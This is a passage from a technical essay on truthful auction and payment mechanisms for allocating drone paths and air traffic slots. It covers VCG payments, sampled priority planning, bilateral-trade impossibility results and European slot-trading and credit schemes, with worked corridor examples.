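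But the operator has to guess when the software needs correcting. Suppose that on another day the photographer's flight is worth only 50 in the first window and 10 in the second, and the delivery firm again reports 60 and 20. The delivery firm wins the first window and pays 50 for it, though the window is worth only 12 to the firm. The surveyor gets the second window, and the photographer doesn't fly. Welfare is 41 instead of the 87 that honest reports would have given.

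The same reasoning limits how much an operator can gain by lying. If the other reports are fixed, the gain is at most the amount by which the honest allocation falls short of the best one. In the original corridor, that limit is 1. In a large airspace it may be large, because the shortfall is totaled over all flights. If the best plan for 1,000 flights is worth 100,000 and the software comes within 1 percent of it, the limit on one operator's gain is 1,000, or ten times the value of an average flight.

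### Choosing the best from a fixed range

A rule is maximal-in-range if it always chooses the allocation with the highest reported welfare from a set that no report can change, called the rule's range. The quick rule is not maximal-in-range because it can produce either the order worth 137 or the order worth 138, depending on the reports, but doesn't always choose the better one.

To see why the condition restores truthfulness, let *S* be the range. If the authority chooses allocation *a*, an operator's utility is *w*(*a*) + *R*(*a*) − *M*, as in the ordinary VCG proof, except that *M* is now the highest total the others could reach within *S*. The operator can't influence *M*. An honest report makes the authority choose the allocation in *S* with the largest *w*(*a*) + *R*(*a*). A false report can only lead to another allocation in *S*, where this sum is no larger. The operator therefore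 can't gain by lying, even if every allocation in *S* is poor.

Enlarging the range never lowers the best welfare within it, but the search usually takes longer, as *Single Parameter Combinatorial Auctions with Partially Public Valuations* (2010) notes. Restricting the range can also have strange effects. Nisan and Ronen study auctions in which bidders may have any values for any bundles of items. They prove that a truthful rule with VCG payments that doesn't always find the best allocation must sometimes withhold an item from the only bidder who wants it.

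### Three mechanisms for finding paths

Friedrich and colleagues built three truthful mechanisms for operators that each report a value and a cost per time step. Each drone in their model waits before take-off in a private garage, where it blocks nobody, and disappears when it reaches its goal. A drone can therefore always avoid a conflict by leaving later.

Payment-CBS finds the best allocation with an existing method, conflict-based search. The software first plans each drone's shortest path as if the others were absent. Suppose two drones would reach the same crossing at step 4. The software makes two copies of the plan, each barring a different one of the two drones from the crossing at that step, and replans the barred drone's path. It then selects whichever remaining plan has the highest reported welfare and checks it for collisions in the same way. Restrictions can never raise a plan's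 welfare, so the first collision-free plan it selects is the best one. To set the payments, the software repeats the search once for each operator, leaving that operator out.

Exhaustive-PBS also starts from the shortest paths and makes two copies when it finds a collision, but each copy gives one of the two drones priority for the whole flight, and the other has to plan around it. Ordinary priority-based search follows the copy with the higher reported welfare and stops at the first plan without a collision, so a false report can change which plans it reaches. Friedrich and colleagues instead make the software complete every copy and choose the best result. The set of results depends only on the starts, the goals and a fixed numbering of the drones, so the mechanism is maximal-in-range. With ten drones, however, a single branch can need up to 45 priority decisions, and the number of branches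 can grow exponentially.

Monte-Carlo prioritized planning limits the work in advance:

1. The software draws a fixed number of random priority orders without looking at the reported values and costs.
2. For each order, it plans the drones one at a time. Each drone gets the shortest path that avoids the drones planned before it.
3. It adds up the reported welfare of each resulting plan and chooses the highest.
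4. It calculates the payments from the same set of plans.

With 100 orders and 3,000 drones, this takes 300,000 path searches, each for a single drone. Many popular fast planners would not be truthful with VCG payments, because they use reported costs to decide where to search.

Exhaustive-PBS and Monte-Carlo prioritized planning calculate payments without further path planning. To measure the loss an operator imposes on the others, the software sets that operator's value and cost to zero, leaves its path in every plan, and finds the plan that would then be best. The operator pays the difference between the others' total in that plan and in the chosen one.

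This shortcut wastes some airspace. If a plan gives a drone a path that costs more than the flight is worth, the drone stays on the ground, but lower-priority drones must still avoid its path. If the software released that space, the drone's report could change the other drones' paths, and the range would no longer be fixed. This waste resembles the strange effect in Nisan and Ronen's theorem, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply to operators that report only two numbers.

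### Sampling orders in the corridor

Suppose the authority draws two orders for the corridor and neither puts the photographer first.

| Order | Photographer | Delivery firm | Surveyor | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyor, photographer, delivery firm | 20 | 8 | 30 | 58 |
| Delivery firm, photographer, surveyor | 20 | 12 | 28 | 60 |

The authority chooses the order worth 60. The delivery firm pays 2 because the other two operators would get a total of 50 in the other order but get only 48 in this one. The photographer and the surveyor pay nothing. If the surveyor exaggerated to get the first window, it would pay 4 for an improvement worth 2. If the delivery firm understated its value to avoid paying, its utility would fall from 10 to 8. The photographer is second in both orders, so it cannot gain by misreporting. Every operator does best by reporting truthfully, although welfare is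 less than half of the possible 138.

More draws make such a result unlikely. Two of the six orders put the photographer first, so five independent draws include at least one of them with probability 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 0.87. Average welfare rises from 79 with one draw to about 127 with five.

Sampling works less well when there are many separate conflicts. Suppose a city has ten such corridors, far apart, each with its own photographer, delivery firm and surveyor. A random order of all 30 operators puts all ten photographers first in their corridors only once in 59,049 draws on average. The best of 100 random orders typically puts about seven first. If the authority draws five orders for each corridor separately, nearly nine photographers come first on average, with a twentieth of the path planning. The method is still truthful if the authority divides the city by the flights' starts and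 goals, not by their reported values.

The authority can also use facts that operators can't misreport. Friedrich and colleagues suggest drawing only orders that give high priority to operators known to have high costs. If the authority could verify which flight was the wedding flight, it could draw from only the two orders that put the photographer first, and welfare would be at least 137.

### Experiments with up to 3,000 drones

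Friedrich and colleagues tested the mechanisms on four standard two-dimensional maps, including a 32-by-32 grid with obstacles and a map of part of Paris. The largest tests had 3,000 drones on the small grid and 1,000 or 1,500 on the other maps. For each setting, they generated 100 cases and allowed an hour per case, or an hour and a half on the two largest maps. They drew values uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and chose random costs per step that were low enough to make every flight worthwhile on its shortest path. The sampling mechanism used 100 orders.

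Payment-CBS achieved the highest welfare but ran out of time as the number of drones grew, and Exhaustive-PBS scaled little better. The sampling mechanism handled far more drones and achieved higher welfare than first come, first served. It also solved every case, including those with thousands of drones, on three-dimensional versions of two of the maps, with five layers. The extra layers made conflicts rarer, so on the three-dimensional Paris map even the best allocation was only slightly better than first come, first served.

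The size of the improvement depends on the assumed values and costs. Friedrich and colleagues note that they could make it as large as they liked by choosing distributions with more variation. They also model first come, first served as a single random order. Real operators choose when to file, so a real queue may do better or worse than a random one. The experiments show how many drones the sampling method can handle, but are weak evidence of how much a city would gain by replacing its queue.

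In a test with 1,810 drones, almost all the payments were zero or very small. Friedrich and colleagues take this as a sign that the drones did little harm to each other, but the payment formula may also explain it. An operator pays only if leaving out its own value and cost would make a different one of the 100 plans best, and removing one flight from 1,810 will rarely do that. In the corridor with two sampled orders, the delivery firm paid 2 for the first window, although the full VCG price was 81. Low payments may make the mechanism easier for operators to accept, but they don't show that there is little competition for the airspace.

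The truthfulness guarantee covers only values and costs. Friedrich and colleagues assume that nobody misreports a start or a goal, because a path to the wrong place would be useless. That assumption is reasonable if drones must follow their assigned paths, so the authority would have to check that they do. The model also treats each drone as a separate operator, so a company with several drones would need a single payment for its whole fleet, as in the vertiport auction.

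### Auctions for paths and intersections

Auctions offer another way to find paths. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding as a Combinatorial Auction* (Amir, Sharon and Stern, 2015) treats a path as a bundle of places and times. It uses an existing auction design, iBundle, which runs over several rounds. In each round, an operator bids on the paths that suit it best at current prices. For example, an operator whose cost is 1 per step bids on both a three-step path priced at 1 and a free four-step path, because each costs it 4 in total. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the delay an operator is willing to accept, so the bids need a compact format.

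The auction can find the best allocation and resist manipulation, but Friedrich and colleagues judge from published tests that it can handle only about as many drones as conflict-based search. Payment-CBS also finds the best allocation and resists manipulation, using two numbers from each operator instead of rounds of bids. *Negotiated path planning for non-cooperative multi-robot systems* makes the auction faster by limiting the initial number of bids, but according to Friedrich and colleagues, the auction is then no longer strategyproof.

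Holding a small auction wherever paths cross avoids planning whole paths centrally. *SPARCAS* (2019) runs a separate VCG auction at each intersection, and *SOCIALMAPF* (2022) auctions the right of way when robots meet in places such as doorways and narrow hallways. Both describe their auctions as truthful, but the proof in *SPARCAS* covers one intersection at a time, and Friedrich and colleagues point out that the analysis in *SOCIALMAPF* applies only to robots that plan just one move ahead.

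An operator that looks further ahead may do better by bidding less than its flight is worth. Suppose a flight must cross two intersections and is worth 10 if it isn't delayed and 0 if it is. A rival bids 4 at the first intersection, and another rival is equally likely to bid 3 or 12 at the second. A flight that gets through the first gains 7 at the second if the rival there bids 3, and 0 if that rival bids 12. Getting through the first is therefore worth 3.5 on average, but an operator that bids 10 there will pay 4. The right bid depends on a forecast of later traffic, so the operator again has to guess about its rivals.

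### Keeping a planner that is only approximate

An authority may prefer to keep its best approximate planner and accept that operators can sometimes gain by lying. Chakrabarti and Dixit tested how often this happens, using a planner for aircraft landing through a shared corridor. The planner first computes a set of paths without collisions. Then, for each pair of aircraft at each moment, it calculates where a dividing line between them would suit each aircraft best and places the line halfway between those two positions. The lines give each aircraft its own zone, in which it plans its own path.

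They ran 70 trials with three aircraft and random starting positions, goals and costs. In each trial they compared honest reporting with a lie in which one aircraft multiplied its reported costs by 100. Without payments, lying left that aircraft better off by an average of about 240,000 in the paper's cost units. With VCG-style payments, honesty left it better off by an average of about 2.74 million, although it still gained from lying in some trials.

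An average is weak protection against an operator that can run the planner and see when a lie will work. The trials also tested only one very large exaggeration, and a smaller one might have worked more often. Nisan and Ronen's result implies that in each trial where lying helped the aircraft, the planner's allocation from truthful reports fell short of the best one by at least as much as the aircraft gained.

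Computing time is a more immediate obstacle. The central planner took 147 seconds for three aircraft, 347 for four and 924 for five, while the landings themselves took about 20 seconds. The number of separate optimisations, including those for the payments, rises from 17 to 26 to 37, and each one takes longer, from about 9 seconds with three aircraft to 25 with five. Optimising the dividing lines lowered total costs by only about 0.04 percent compared with always drawing the line halfway between two aircraft.

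Nisan and Ronen's second-chance mechanism makes lying less attractive while keeping the same planner. Each operator submits its report along with a short program that suggests other inputs for the planner to try. The authority runs the planner on the real reports and on each suggestion, then uses the real reports to choose the best result. Under the quick rule for the corridor, the surveyor could report its true value and suggest that the planner also try a value of 9. The authority would find the order worth 138, and the surveyor would get the third window for free without lying.

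Under this mechanism, an operator that knows a useful lie does at least as well by submitting it as a suggestion, because the authority will use it only if it improves the total. This assumes that the operator doesn't also know how to exploit its rivals' suggestions. Each suggestion requires another run of the planner, which would take little time with the quick rule, but the landing planner is already too slow.

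### Testing two claims of truthfulness

*Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (Anand, Ali and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a mechanism that considers only plans they count as fair. One test requires that no two operators' welfare differ by more than a set amount. With a limit of 20 in the corridor, only the order delivery firm, photographer, surveyor passes, and welfare is then 60. They state that the mechanism is strategyproof when only the cost per step is private, but give no proof.

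The claim has two problems. The software uses reported costs to decide which plans are fair, so a false report can change the range. The payment is also wrong, even if the range is fixed. Each operator pays the full length of its path multiplied by a threshold, which is the lowest reported cost at which its path would change. Suppose a flight is worth 30 and can take a path of two steps or one of three. Giving it the short path costs the other operators 4, so the authority does so only if the flight's reported cost per step is at least 4. The definition of the threshold doesn't make it entirely clear whether an operator on the long path also pays, so the table shows the operator's utility in both cases and under VCG.

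| Payment for short path / long path | True cost 5, honest | True cost 5, reports 3 | True cost 3, honest | True cost 3, reports 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 0 | 12 | 15 | 21 | 16 |
| 8 / 12 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| 4 / 0 (VCG) | 16 | 15 | 21 | 20 |

Under each version of the threshold payment, an operator can gain by lying in one case. The VCG payment keeps reports truthful because it charges an operator for the harm done by saving one step, while the threshold payment charges for every step of the path.

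In *A Two-stage Mechanism for Prioritized Trajectory Planning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Chen, Kizilkale and Arcak (2025) let each aircraft adjust the path the authority recommends and charge it for the costs its actual path imposes on others. They prove that the mechanism is truthful if the authority finds the exact best plan and sets the operators' weights in advance. They then consider letting the weights depend on the reports, for example by giving more weight to an aircraft that reports a low battery.

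In Chen and colleagues' simulation of six aircraft, a more distant destination earned a higher weight. One aircraft reported a false destination, received a better path and then flew to its real destination. Friedrich and colleagues assume that operators don't tell this kind of lie. Even with VCG payments, the lie reduced the aircraft's cost from 62.9 to 15.7. Falsely reporting that it needed less distance from other aircraft reduced its cost to 1.7. Chen and colleagues therefore add a large charge whenever an aircraft departs from its recommended path. With this charge, the aircraft's cost was 169.9 for the first lie and 162.3 for the second, so it did better by reporting truthfully.

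Their proof for this version assumes that a liar always wants to depart from the recommended path. This may not hold when there are few options. Suppose the surveyor gets the newcomer's weight of 3 in the corridor by falsely reporting a low battery. Its utility again rises from 28 to 28.33, and it flies as the authority recommended, so the extra charge never applies. Chen and colleagues argue that such coincidences are rare among possible cost functions, but an operator can look for a lie that produces one.

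Honest operators can also incur the extra charge. If the planner misses the best plan, an honest aircraft may have good reason to improve its path, and it will be charged for doing so. It will also be charged if it swerves to avoid a gust of wind, even though Chen and colleagues let aircraft adjust their paths so that they could respond to local changes. The authority could ignore small deviations from the plan, but then a liar could also make them without being charged.

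## Compensating operators for slots they already hold

In the auctions described so far, operators only pay. But an airline that already holds a landing slot can refuse any exchange that leaves it worse off than keeping the slot. The authority therefore has to compensate the airline for what it gives up, which gives the airline a reason to overstate its loss.

Suppose the delivery firm already holds the corridor's first window and the photographer holds the second. As before, the photographer would gain 80 from exchanging windows and the delivery firm would lose only 2. But the delivery firm may claim a loss of 70 to get a high price, and the photographer may report a gain of only 50 to get a low one. The reported loss then exceeds the reported gain, so the exchange doesn't happen.

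With VCG payments, neither operator would gain by lying. The photographer would pay the 2 that the delivery firm loses, and the delivery firm would receive the 80 that the photographer gains, so neither could influence its own price. But the authority would have to cover the remaining 78 from another source.

It also can't predict which way each operator will exaggerate. Kim and colleagues point out that an airline that holds slots may buy or sell, depending on the price.

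### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

No cleverer payment rule can avoid this problem in general. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved it for the simplest exchange, in which one operator holds a slot and one other wants it. Each knows its own value and treats the other's as random and independent of its own. Each value can fall anywhere within a range that has no gaps, and the two ranges overlap. Both operators care only about their average gain in money. Under these conditions, no mechanism can have all four of these properties:

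- The slot always ends up with the operator that values it more.
- Truthful reporting is best on average when the other operator is truthful.
- Each operator, knowing its own value, expects not to lose by taking part.
- The mechanism needs no outside money.

Because of the revelation principle, the theorem also covers haggling, sealed bids and any other procedure.

The first step of the proof is to find how much a holder must gain if it is to report truthfully. A holder that values the slot at 50 could copy the report of one that values it at 51. It would sell as often and for the same money, but give up 1 less each time. Truthful reporting must therefore leave it better off than the other holder by at least that much. Adding up these differences from the highest possible value downwards gives the least that a holder with any particular value must expect to gain. The same argument gives a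 minimum for buyers, starting from the lowest value. These minimums depend on which reports lead to a sale, but not on how the mechanism arranges the payments.

If both values have the same range and the slot moves whenever the buyer values it more, VCG payments provide exactly the minimums. The buyer pays the holder's value and the holder receives the buyer's, so each gains the full difference between the two. Their combined gain is twice what the exchange creates, so half of it has to come from outside. If the ranges overlap only partly, the authority can reduce this subsidy, for example by charging every buyer at least the lowest value a buyer could have, but can never eliminate it.

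The theorem fails if the possible values have gaps. If a holder's value is always 1 or 4 and a buyer's is always 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that even a small chance of values in between makes full efficiency impossible again.

In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) find that full efficiency is sometimes possible if what a trader would pay depends on how much money it has. This probably won't help airlines much, since the price of one slot is a small sum to most of them. Kim and colleagues prove that using credits doesn't avoid the theorem either.

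### What one slot loses

Suppose the holder's value *h* and the buyer's value *b* are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The buyer values the slot more than the holder does half the time, and in those cases the difference averages 1/3, so the full gains from trade average 1/6. VCG payments would give each operator the whole difference, so their combined gain would average 1/3. The average subsidy is therefore 1/6, equal to the average gains from trade.

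A mechanism without a subsidy has to give up some trades. With these values, the minimum gains of the two operators add up to an average of 1 − (*b* − *h*) per trade, while the trade creates *b* − *h*, so *b* − *h* must average at least 1/2 across completed trades. It averages only 1/3 when every worthwhile trade goes through. Dropping the trades that gain least raises this average with the smallest loss of total gains. If the slot moves only when *b* − *h* is at least *g*, the average becomes (1 + 2*g*)/3, which reaches 1/2 at *g* = 1/4. This rule stops 44 percent of worthwhile trades, but because those are the ones worth least, the average gain is still 9/64, or about 84 percent of the full gains.

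Operators can reach this limit by themselves with a simple procedure that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied. The holder and the buyer each name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the holder's. In one equilibrium, a holder with value *h* asks for 2*h*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. A holder with a value of 0.30 then asks for 0.45 and a buyer with a value of 0.50 offers about 0.42, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.20. Although operators don't name their true values in this equilibrium, no self-financing rule could produce a larger average gain.

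The table compares this procedure with some others.

| Rule | When the slot moves | Average gain | Share of full gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG with a subsidy of 1/6 | *b* is above *h* | 1/6 | 100% |
| Both name a price and trade at the midpoint | *b* is at least 1/4 above *h* | 9/64 | 84% |
| Authority fixes the price at 1/2 | *h* is below 1/2 and *b* above | 1/8 | 75% |
| Holder names the price | *b* is at least halfway from *h* to 1 | 1/8 | 75% |
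| Profit-seeking broker sets the terms | *b* is at least 1/2 above *h* | 1/12 | 50% |

The fixed price is strategyproof because each operator only has to say yes or no. Operators don't have to guess about each other, and the result falls only nine percentage points short of the best self-financing rule. A fixed price can do worse in other cases, but *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that it can still capture at least half the gains if the holder's median value is below the buyer's. The authority still has to know roughly what slots are worth to set a sensible price. The last row shows the risk of letting a private company run the exchange for profit, since it would restrict trade to raise its margin.

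### Requiring operators to take part

The expected-externality mechanism, which d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proposed in 1979, achieves full efficiency without a subsidy, but some operators expect to lose by taking part. It charges each operator for the average loss its report would cause, given the values its rival might have, whereas VCG charges a winner for the loss it actually causes.

In the one-slot example, an operator that reports *r* gets the slot whenever its rival's value is below *r*. The rival loses *r*²/2 on average as a result, so the operator pays the rival *r*²/2 whether or not it wins. An operator with value *v* expects to gain *vr* − *r*²/2 from its report, which is largest at *r* = *v*, so truthful reporting is best on average. The rival's own report doesn't change the amount it receives, so it can keep the payment without affecting its incentives, and the payments balance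 exactly.

A truthful operator expects *v*²/2 + 1/6, including the average payment of 1/6 from its rival. That is good for an operator that starts with nothing, but a holder with a value of 0.90 expects only about 0.57, and it could have had 0.90 by staying out. The holder will usually keep the slot, but it pays its rival about 0.41 whether or not it does.

A fixed payment from the buyer to the holder can reduce this loss but can't remove it for everyone. The buyer's expected gain is never below 1/6, so the buyer can afford to pay 1/6 whatever its value. A holder with a value of 1 then expects 5/6 and still loses 1/6, the same amount as the subsidy that VCG payments needed.

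The two operators might still agree to the mechanism before they know their values. If the fixed payment is 1/4, each expects to gain 1/12, averaged over its possible values. An authority could ask airlines to join at the start of a season, when they don't yet know which flights will be urgent on a foggy morning, but it would have to hold them to the agreement when that morning came. Initial rights would then entitle an airline to take part in the exchange on stated terms, but not to keep a particular slot. The authority would also need a good estimate of how values vary, because a charge based on the wrong averages would no longer reward truthful reports.

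### Dividing ownership before the trade

An authority can keep participation voluntary if it divides the initial rights evenly enough. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) consider several partners who each own a share of one asset. They prove that when the partners' values are independent and come from the same distribution, equal shares always permit a mechanism that is efficient, incentive compatible, voluntary and budget balanced, while sole ownership never does.

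The one-slot example shows why. An operator with a share *s* of the slot gives up *sv* by taking part in the expected-externality mechanism, so its net gain is

*v*²/2 + 1/6 − *sv*.

An operator's expected gain is lowest when its value *v* equals its share *s*, where the gain is 1/6 − *s*²/2. With half the slot each, both operators expect to gain at least 1/24 whatever their values. With unequal shares, a fixed payment from the smaller owner to the larger can make up for the larger one's loss as long as the two operators' minimum gains add up to at least zero, which they do when neither share exceeds about 79 percent. When one operator owns the whole slot, the sum is −1/6, the same shortfall as before.

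A half-owner with a value of 0.50 is as likely to buy the other half as to sell its own. It therefore has no reason to overstate or understate its value, and the mechanism doesn't have to pay it to report honestly. A sole holder can only sell, so it always has a reason to overstate its value.

Cramton and colleagues also turn the mechanism into a bidding game. The highest bidder gets the slot, and each operator pays its own bid minus the average of the others' bids, or receives money if the result is negative. The authority needs to know how values vary only when shares are unequal, because the fixed payments then depend on it. A more familiar auction, in which all the operators share the winning bid equally, also works when shares are equal or close to equal. If values are uniformly distributed, it works only if no operator owns more than 57.7 percent of a slot with two operators, or 5.54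 percent with 20.

Airlines can't divide a landing slot, but each can hold a share of it in the form of a chance of getting it. Cramton and colleagues discuss an FAA proposal to allocate landing slots at busy airports by lottery. They recommend letting the airlines play the bidding game before the draw, with each airline's share equal to its chance of winning. After the draw, the winner is the sole holder, and resale can no longer guarantee an efficient result.

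*Dissolving multi-partnerships efficiently* (Yenmez, 2012) studies a case closer to a landing schedule, with several different goods and participants who each want one. Equal shares in all the goods again permit full efficiency, but it is impossible if each participant owns a separate good, as operators do under ration-by-schedule and first planned, first served.

Loertscher and Wasser (2019), in *Optimal structure and dissolution of partnerships*, find that equal shares are optimal if the participants' values come from the same distribution, but that unequal shares are typically better otherwise. An authority might therefore reasonably give a different share to an airline whose flights usually carry many connecting passengers. Airlines that already hold whole slots would probably resist exchanging them for shares. Shares look more practical for new drone corridors and vertiports, where the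 authority has not yet granted lasting rights.

### A European market for delay

The mechanism in *Allocating Air Traffic Flow Management Slots* (Castelli, Pesenti and Ranieri, 2009; revised version published in 2011) starts from whole slots and gives up truthfulness instead. It applies to a single restricted airport or piece of airspace and treats each flight as if it belonged to a different airline.

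1. Each flight receives a slot for free under first planned, first served.
2. Airlines report what each slot their flight could use would cost them in delay.
3. The software finds the allocation with the lowest total cost and sets a price for every slot.
4. Each flight sells its original slot and buys its new one at these prices.

A flight that accepts a longer delay receives money on balance, and one that moves forward usually pays. The prices make each flight's new slot its best option. Each flight could also keep its original slot at no net cost, so no flight that reports truthfully loses. The cheapest allocation uses the same slots as the original one, so every slot sold has a buyer and the payments add up to zero. The result is in the core, meaning that no group of airlines could do better by trading only with each other.

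Airlines receive nothing for the slots of cancelled flights, because otherwise they could schedule ghost flights just to sell the slots. But this rule removes the reward that Compression offers for releasing a slot, so an airline might not report a cancellation.

Castelli and colleagues tested the mechanism on two real restrictions from August 2008. They drew each flight's delay cost at random between €5 and €20 a minute.

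| | French airspace, 18 flights | London City Airport, 24 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Original delay | 91 minutes | 73 minutes |
| Delay after trading | 93 minutes | 77 minutes |
| Original cost | €1,175 | €957 |
| Cost after trading | €736 | €631 |

Costs fell by about a third in both cases, even though total delay rose slightly. In the French case, one flight whose delay cost €6 a minute moved from 04:51 to 05:21. The extra half hour cost its airline €180, but the airline received €287, so it gained €107 overall. Another flight, whose delay cost €19 a minute, moved from 04:55 to 04:47. Its airline saved €152 and paid €59.

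Several sets of prices can support the same allocation, and they divide the gains differently. With another set of valid prices, the €19 flight's gain falls from €93 to €44, while the gain of a flight that moved back 25 minutes rises from €21 to €85. Airlines would therefore care a great deal about how the software sets prices.

### Trading without revealing costs

Airlines don't have to send their costs to anyone. In the distributed version, the authority announces a price for every slot and each airline replies with the slot it wants. The authority raises the price of any slot requested for several flights, lowers the price of any slot nobody requested, and asks again. The process took 25 rounds in the French case and 39 at London City. If it doesn't settle within a set number of rounds, every flight keeps its original slot. In a second version, airlines bid for flights without a slot,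 one flight at a time, and a higher bid displaces the earlier bidder.

Even when costs are kept private, an airline can still gain by misreporting them. Suppose airline A holds the earlier of two slots and would lose €100 by moving to the later one, while airline B would gain €400 by moving up. Any price difference between the slots from €100 to €400 supports the exchange. Castelli and colleagues show that standard software would pick the lowest, so A would gain nothing. If A reports a loss of €300, the price difference rises to €300 and A gains €200. If A reports more than €400, the exchange falls through, but A is no worse off than if it had reported honestly.

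If the software picks the midpoint of €250 instead, an honest A gains €150 and risks losing that gain by exaggerating. But B can now benefit from understating its gain, since reporting €200 lowers the price to €150. The midpoint still seems the better choice. In the one-slot table, it captures 84 percent of the gains when both operators bid strategically, compared with 75 percent for the lowest price, which amounts to letting the holder name the price.

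Castelli and colleagues argue that an airline that replies falsely in the distributed version is bargaining, whereas in the central version it is lying to an authority that could punish it. This difference may make false replies more acceptable in the distributed version, but the loss from missed exchanges is just as large.

### Flights that cross several restrictions

Many flights need more than one slot. *A market mechanism for multiple air traffic resources* (Brugnara, Castelli and Pesenti, 2023) reports that 47 percent of restricted European flights crossed at least two restrictions in the first week of July 2019. Under current practice, the restriction that causes the longest delay sets the flight's time, and the others have to fit the flight in. The paper's mechanism lets airlines trade bundles of time windows, with one window for each restriction on the route. The windows in a bundle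 have to match the fixed flying time between restrictions. As before, each flight starts with a free bundle, sells it and buys another.

Bundles can make a window that was empty at first useful after the exchange. The flight that takes it pays the authority, which can end up with a small surplus. The authority could give such windows away, but other flights might then prefer a free window to the one they bought.

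The second complication is that with bundles, there may be no prices at which the slots that airlines want fit within capacity, although such prices always exist with a single restriction. Finding the cheapest allocation of bundles is also NP-hard. When the rounds of pricing leave too many flights in a window, Brugnara and colleagues return the excess flights to their original bundles and restart the market without them.

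They tested the method on restrictions from 4 July 2019, using published estimates of delay costs.

| Restrictions | Flights | Original cost | Cost after trading | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two near Marseille | 64 | €1,160 | €620 | €620 |
| Two in Bulgaria | 111 | €960 | €263 | €263 |
| Five, after removing four flights | 832 | €24,364 | €4,191 | €4,170 |
| Two, after removing six flights | 253 | €8,886 | €2,533 | €1,686 |

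Trading could reduce costs by 47 to 89 percent across all the tests. These savings are larger than in the 2008 examples, probably in part because long delays cost more per minute in the newer estimates, so dividing a long delay among several flights saves money. The last row shows that removing even a few flights can be expensive, although costs in that case still fell by 71 percent. In the Marseille case, 24 of the 64 flights kept their original windows, and the authority's surplus was €7.26.

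The Marseille exchange took 37 rounds, but the one with 832 flights took 371, then another 410 after the authority removed four flights. Dispatchers couldn't answer that many questions by hand, so airlines would need software that replies for them. The authority could use the replies to estimate the airlines' costs. In the Marseille case it would have learned little, because it could not put an upper limit on the cost for 86 percent of the bundles.

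All these savings assume that airlines reply honestly, but an airline can have reason to lie without being sure that the lie won't hurt it. In the one-slot example, the holder gains on average by asking too much, though it knows only the range of values the buyer might have. Brugnara and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because an airline would need perfect knowledge of its rivals' costs to be sure.

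Competition is a better reason for optimism. Cramton and colleagues cite a result by Gresik and Satterthwaite that six buyers and six sellers of identical items can achieve 99.31 percent of the gains from trade if values are uniformly distributed. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites several other proofs that losses disappear as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. But time windows aren't identical, and a flight can use only those that fit its route. Many of the Marseille trades were swaps between two flights. If neither flight had another good partner, they were close to the theorem's case of a single holder and buyer, and strategic replies could have stopped some of the swaps. I would therefore treat the reported savings as what the exchange could save if nobody bargained, rather than as a forecast.

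## Using credits instead of money

An airline that gives up a landing slot has to get something in return, but the authority may not be able to offer it money. In *An Auction-Based Mechanism for a Privacy-Preserving Marketplace for ATFM Slots*, Schuetz, Ruiz and colleagues assume that European airlines either aren't allowed to pay each other for slots or don't want to. They propose credits instead, which an airline earns by accepting delay on one flight and spends to avoid delay on another. Credits also partly answer the objection that auctions favour the rich, because a wealthy operator can't buy more of them.

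### What a credit is worth

A credit is worth only the access it will buy later. Schuetz and colleagues suggest that an airline start from what its credits cost to earn. If it earned 60 credits by accepting an extra hour's delay on a flight that loses €10 a minute, each credit cost it €10, so it should bid up to 50 credits for a slot that saves it €500. This is only a rough guide, because the airline can't get the €600 back. If it expects a chance next week to save €25 per credit, it should bid no more than 20 credits for the same slot now.

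Credits can lose their value if airlines supply the slots and the exchange has a known last day. On that day, no airline gives up a useful slot for credits it can never spend. Credits earned the day before would buy nothing, so nobody accepts them that day either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. An exchange with no end date avoids this, but an airline that is about to leave the airport will still spend all its credits.

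A credit can also be worth €10 to one airline and €40 to another. If a slot would save the first airline €300 and the second €800, the first will bid up to 30 credits and the second only up to 20, so the slot goes to the airline that gains less. Schuetz and colleagues accept this outcome, and their mechanism gives slots to the airlines that value them most relative to their own usual costs.

### How many credits each operator gets

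Only an operator's share of the credits matters, since doubling every balance would double the prices. Setting shares by need, the obvious method, lets operators gain credits by exaggerating their needs. Suppose the corridor authority divides 300 credits in proportion to declared delay costs. If the photographer, delivery firm and surveyor honestly declare 80, 2 and 1, they get 289, 7 and 4 credits. If the surveyor declares 82 instead of 1, it gets 150. VCG payments would deter this lie, but here operators pay nothing for their declarations.

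The authority can instead allocate credits in proportion to flights, but airlines choose how many flights to schedule. Suppose two airlines each fly ten aircraft with 180 seats to the same airport. If one switches to twenty aircraft with 90 seats, its share of the credits rises from a half to two thirds, and the airport has ten more arrivals to fit in. Allocating credits by seats removes that incentive but rewards flying large aircraft half empty. Basing the allocation on last year's figures only delays the reward for such changes.

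Schuetz and colleagues propose starting every airline with the same number of credits, such as 100. A large airline needs more credits to protect its important flights, but it also has more flights it can delay to earn them. An airline with one flight a day may need credits before it has had a chance to earn any. Schuetz and colleagues haven't tested whether equal amounts work as intended. A company could also get twice as many starting credits by registering as two airlines.

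### The SlotMachine auction

The proposal comes from SlotMachine, a European research project whose partners included EUROCONTROL, Swiss International Air Lines and the technology company Frequentis. The proposal would let airlines exchange slots with each other, which the User-Driven Prioritisation Process mostly doesn't allow.

1. The Network Manager announces a restriction, and SlotMachine retrieves the first planned, first served list.
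2. Airlines submit their preferences in encrypted form.
3. The software searches for better lists.
4. The airlines and the airport review the best lists and can reject any of them.
5. The Network Manager checks that the remaining lists are feasible and chooses one. SlotMachine then transfers the credits.

An airline can leave a flight out or enter it in one of three ways. It can offer the flight as flexible and state how much extra delay it would accept, at one credit per minute. It can enter the flight as a priority, giving the earliest and latest acceptable times and bidding credits for slots between them. Or it can bid for a better slot but agree to take credits for a worse one if the bid fails.

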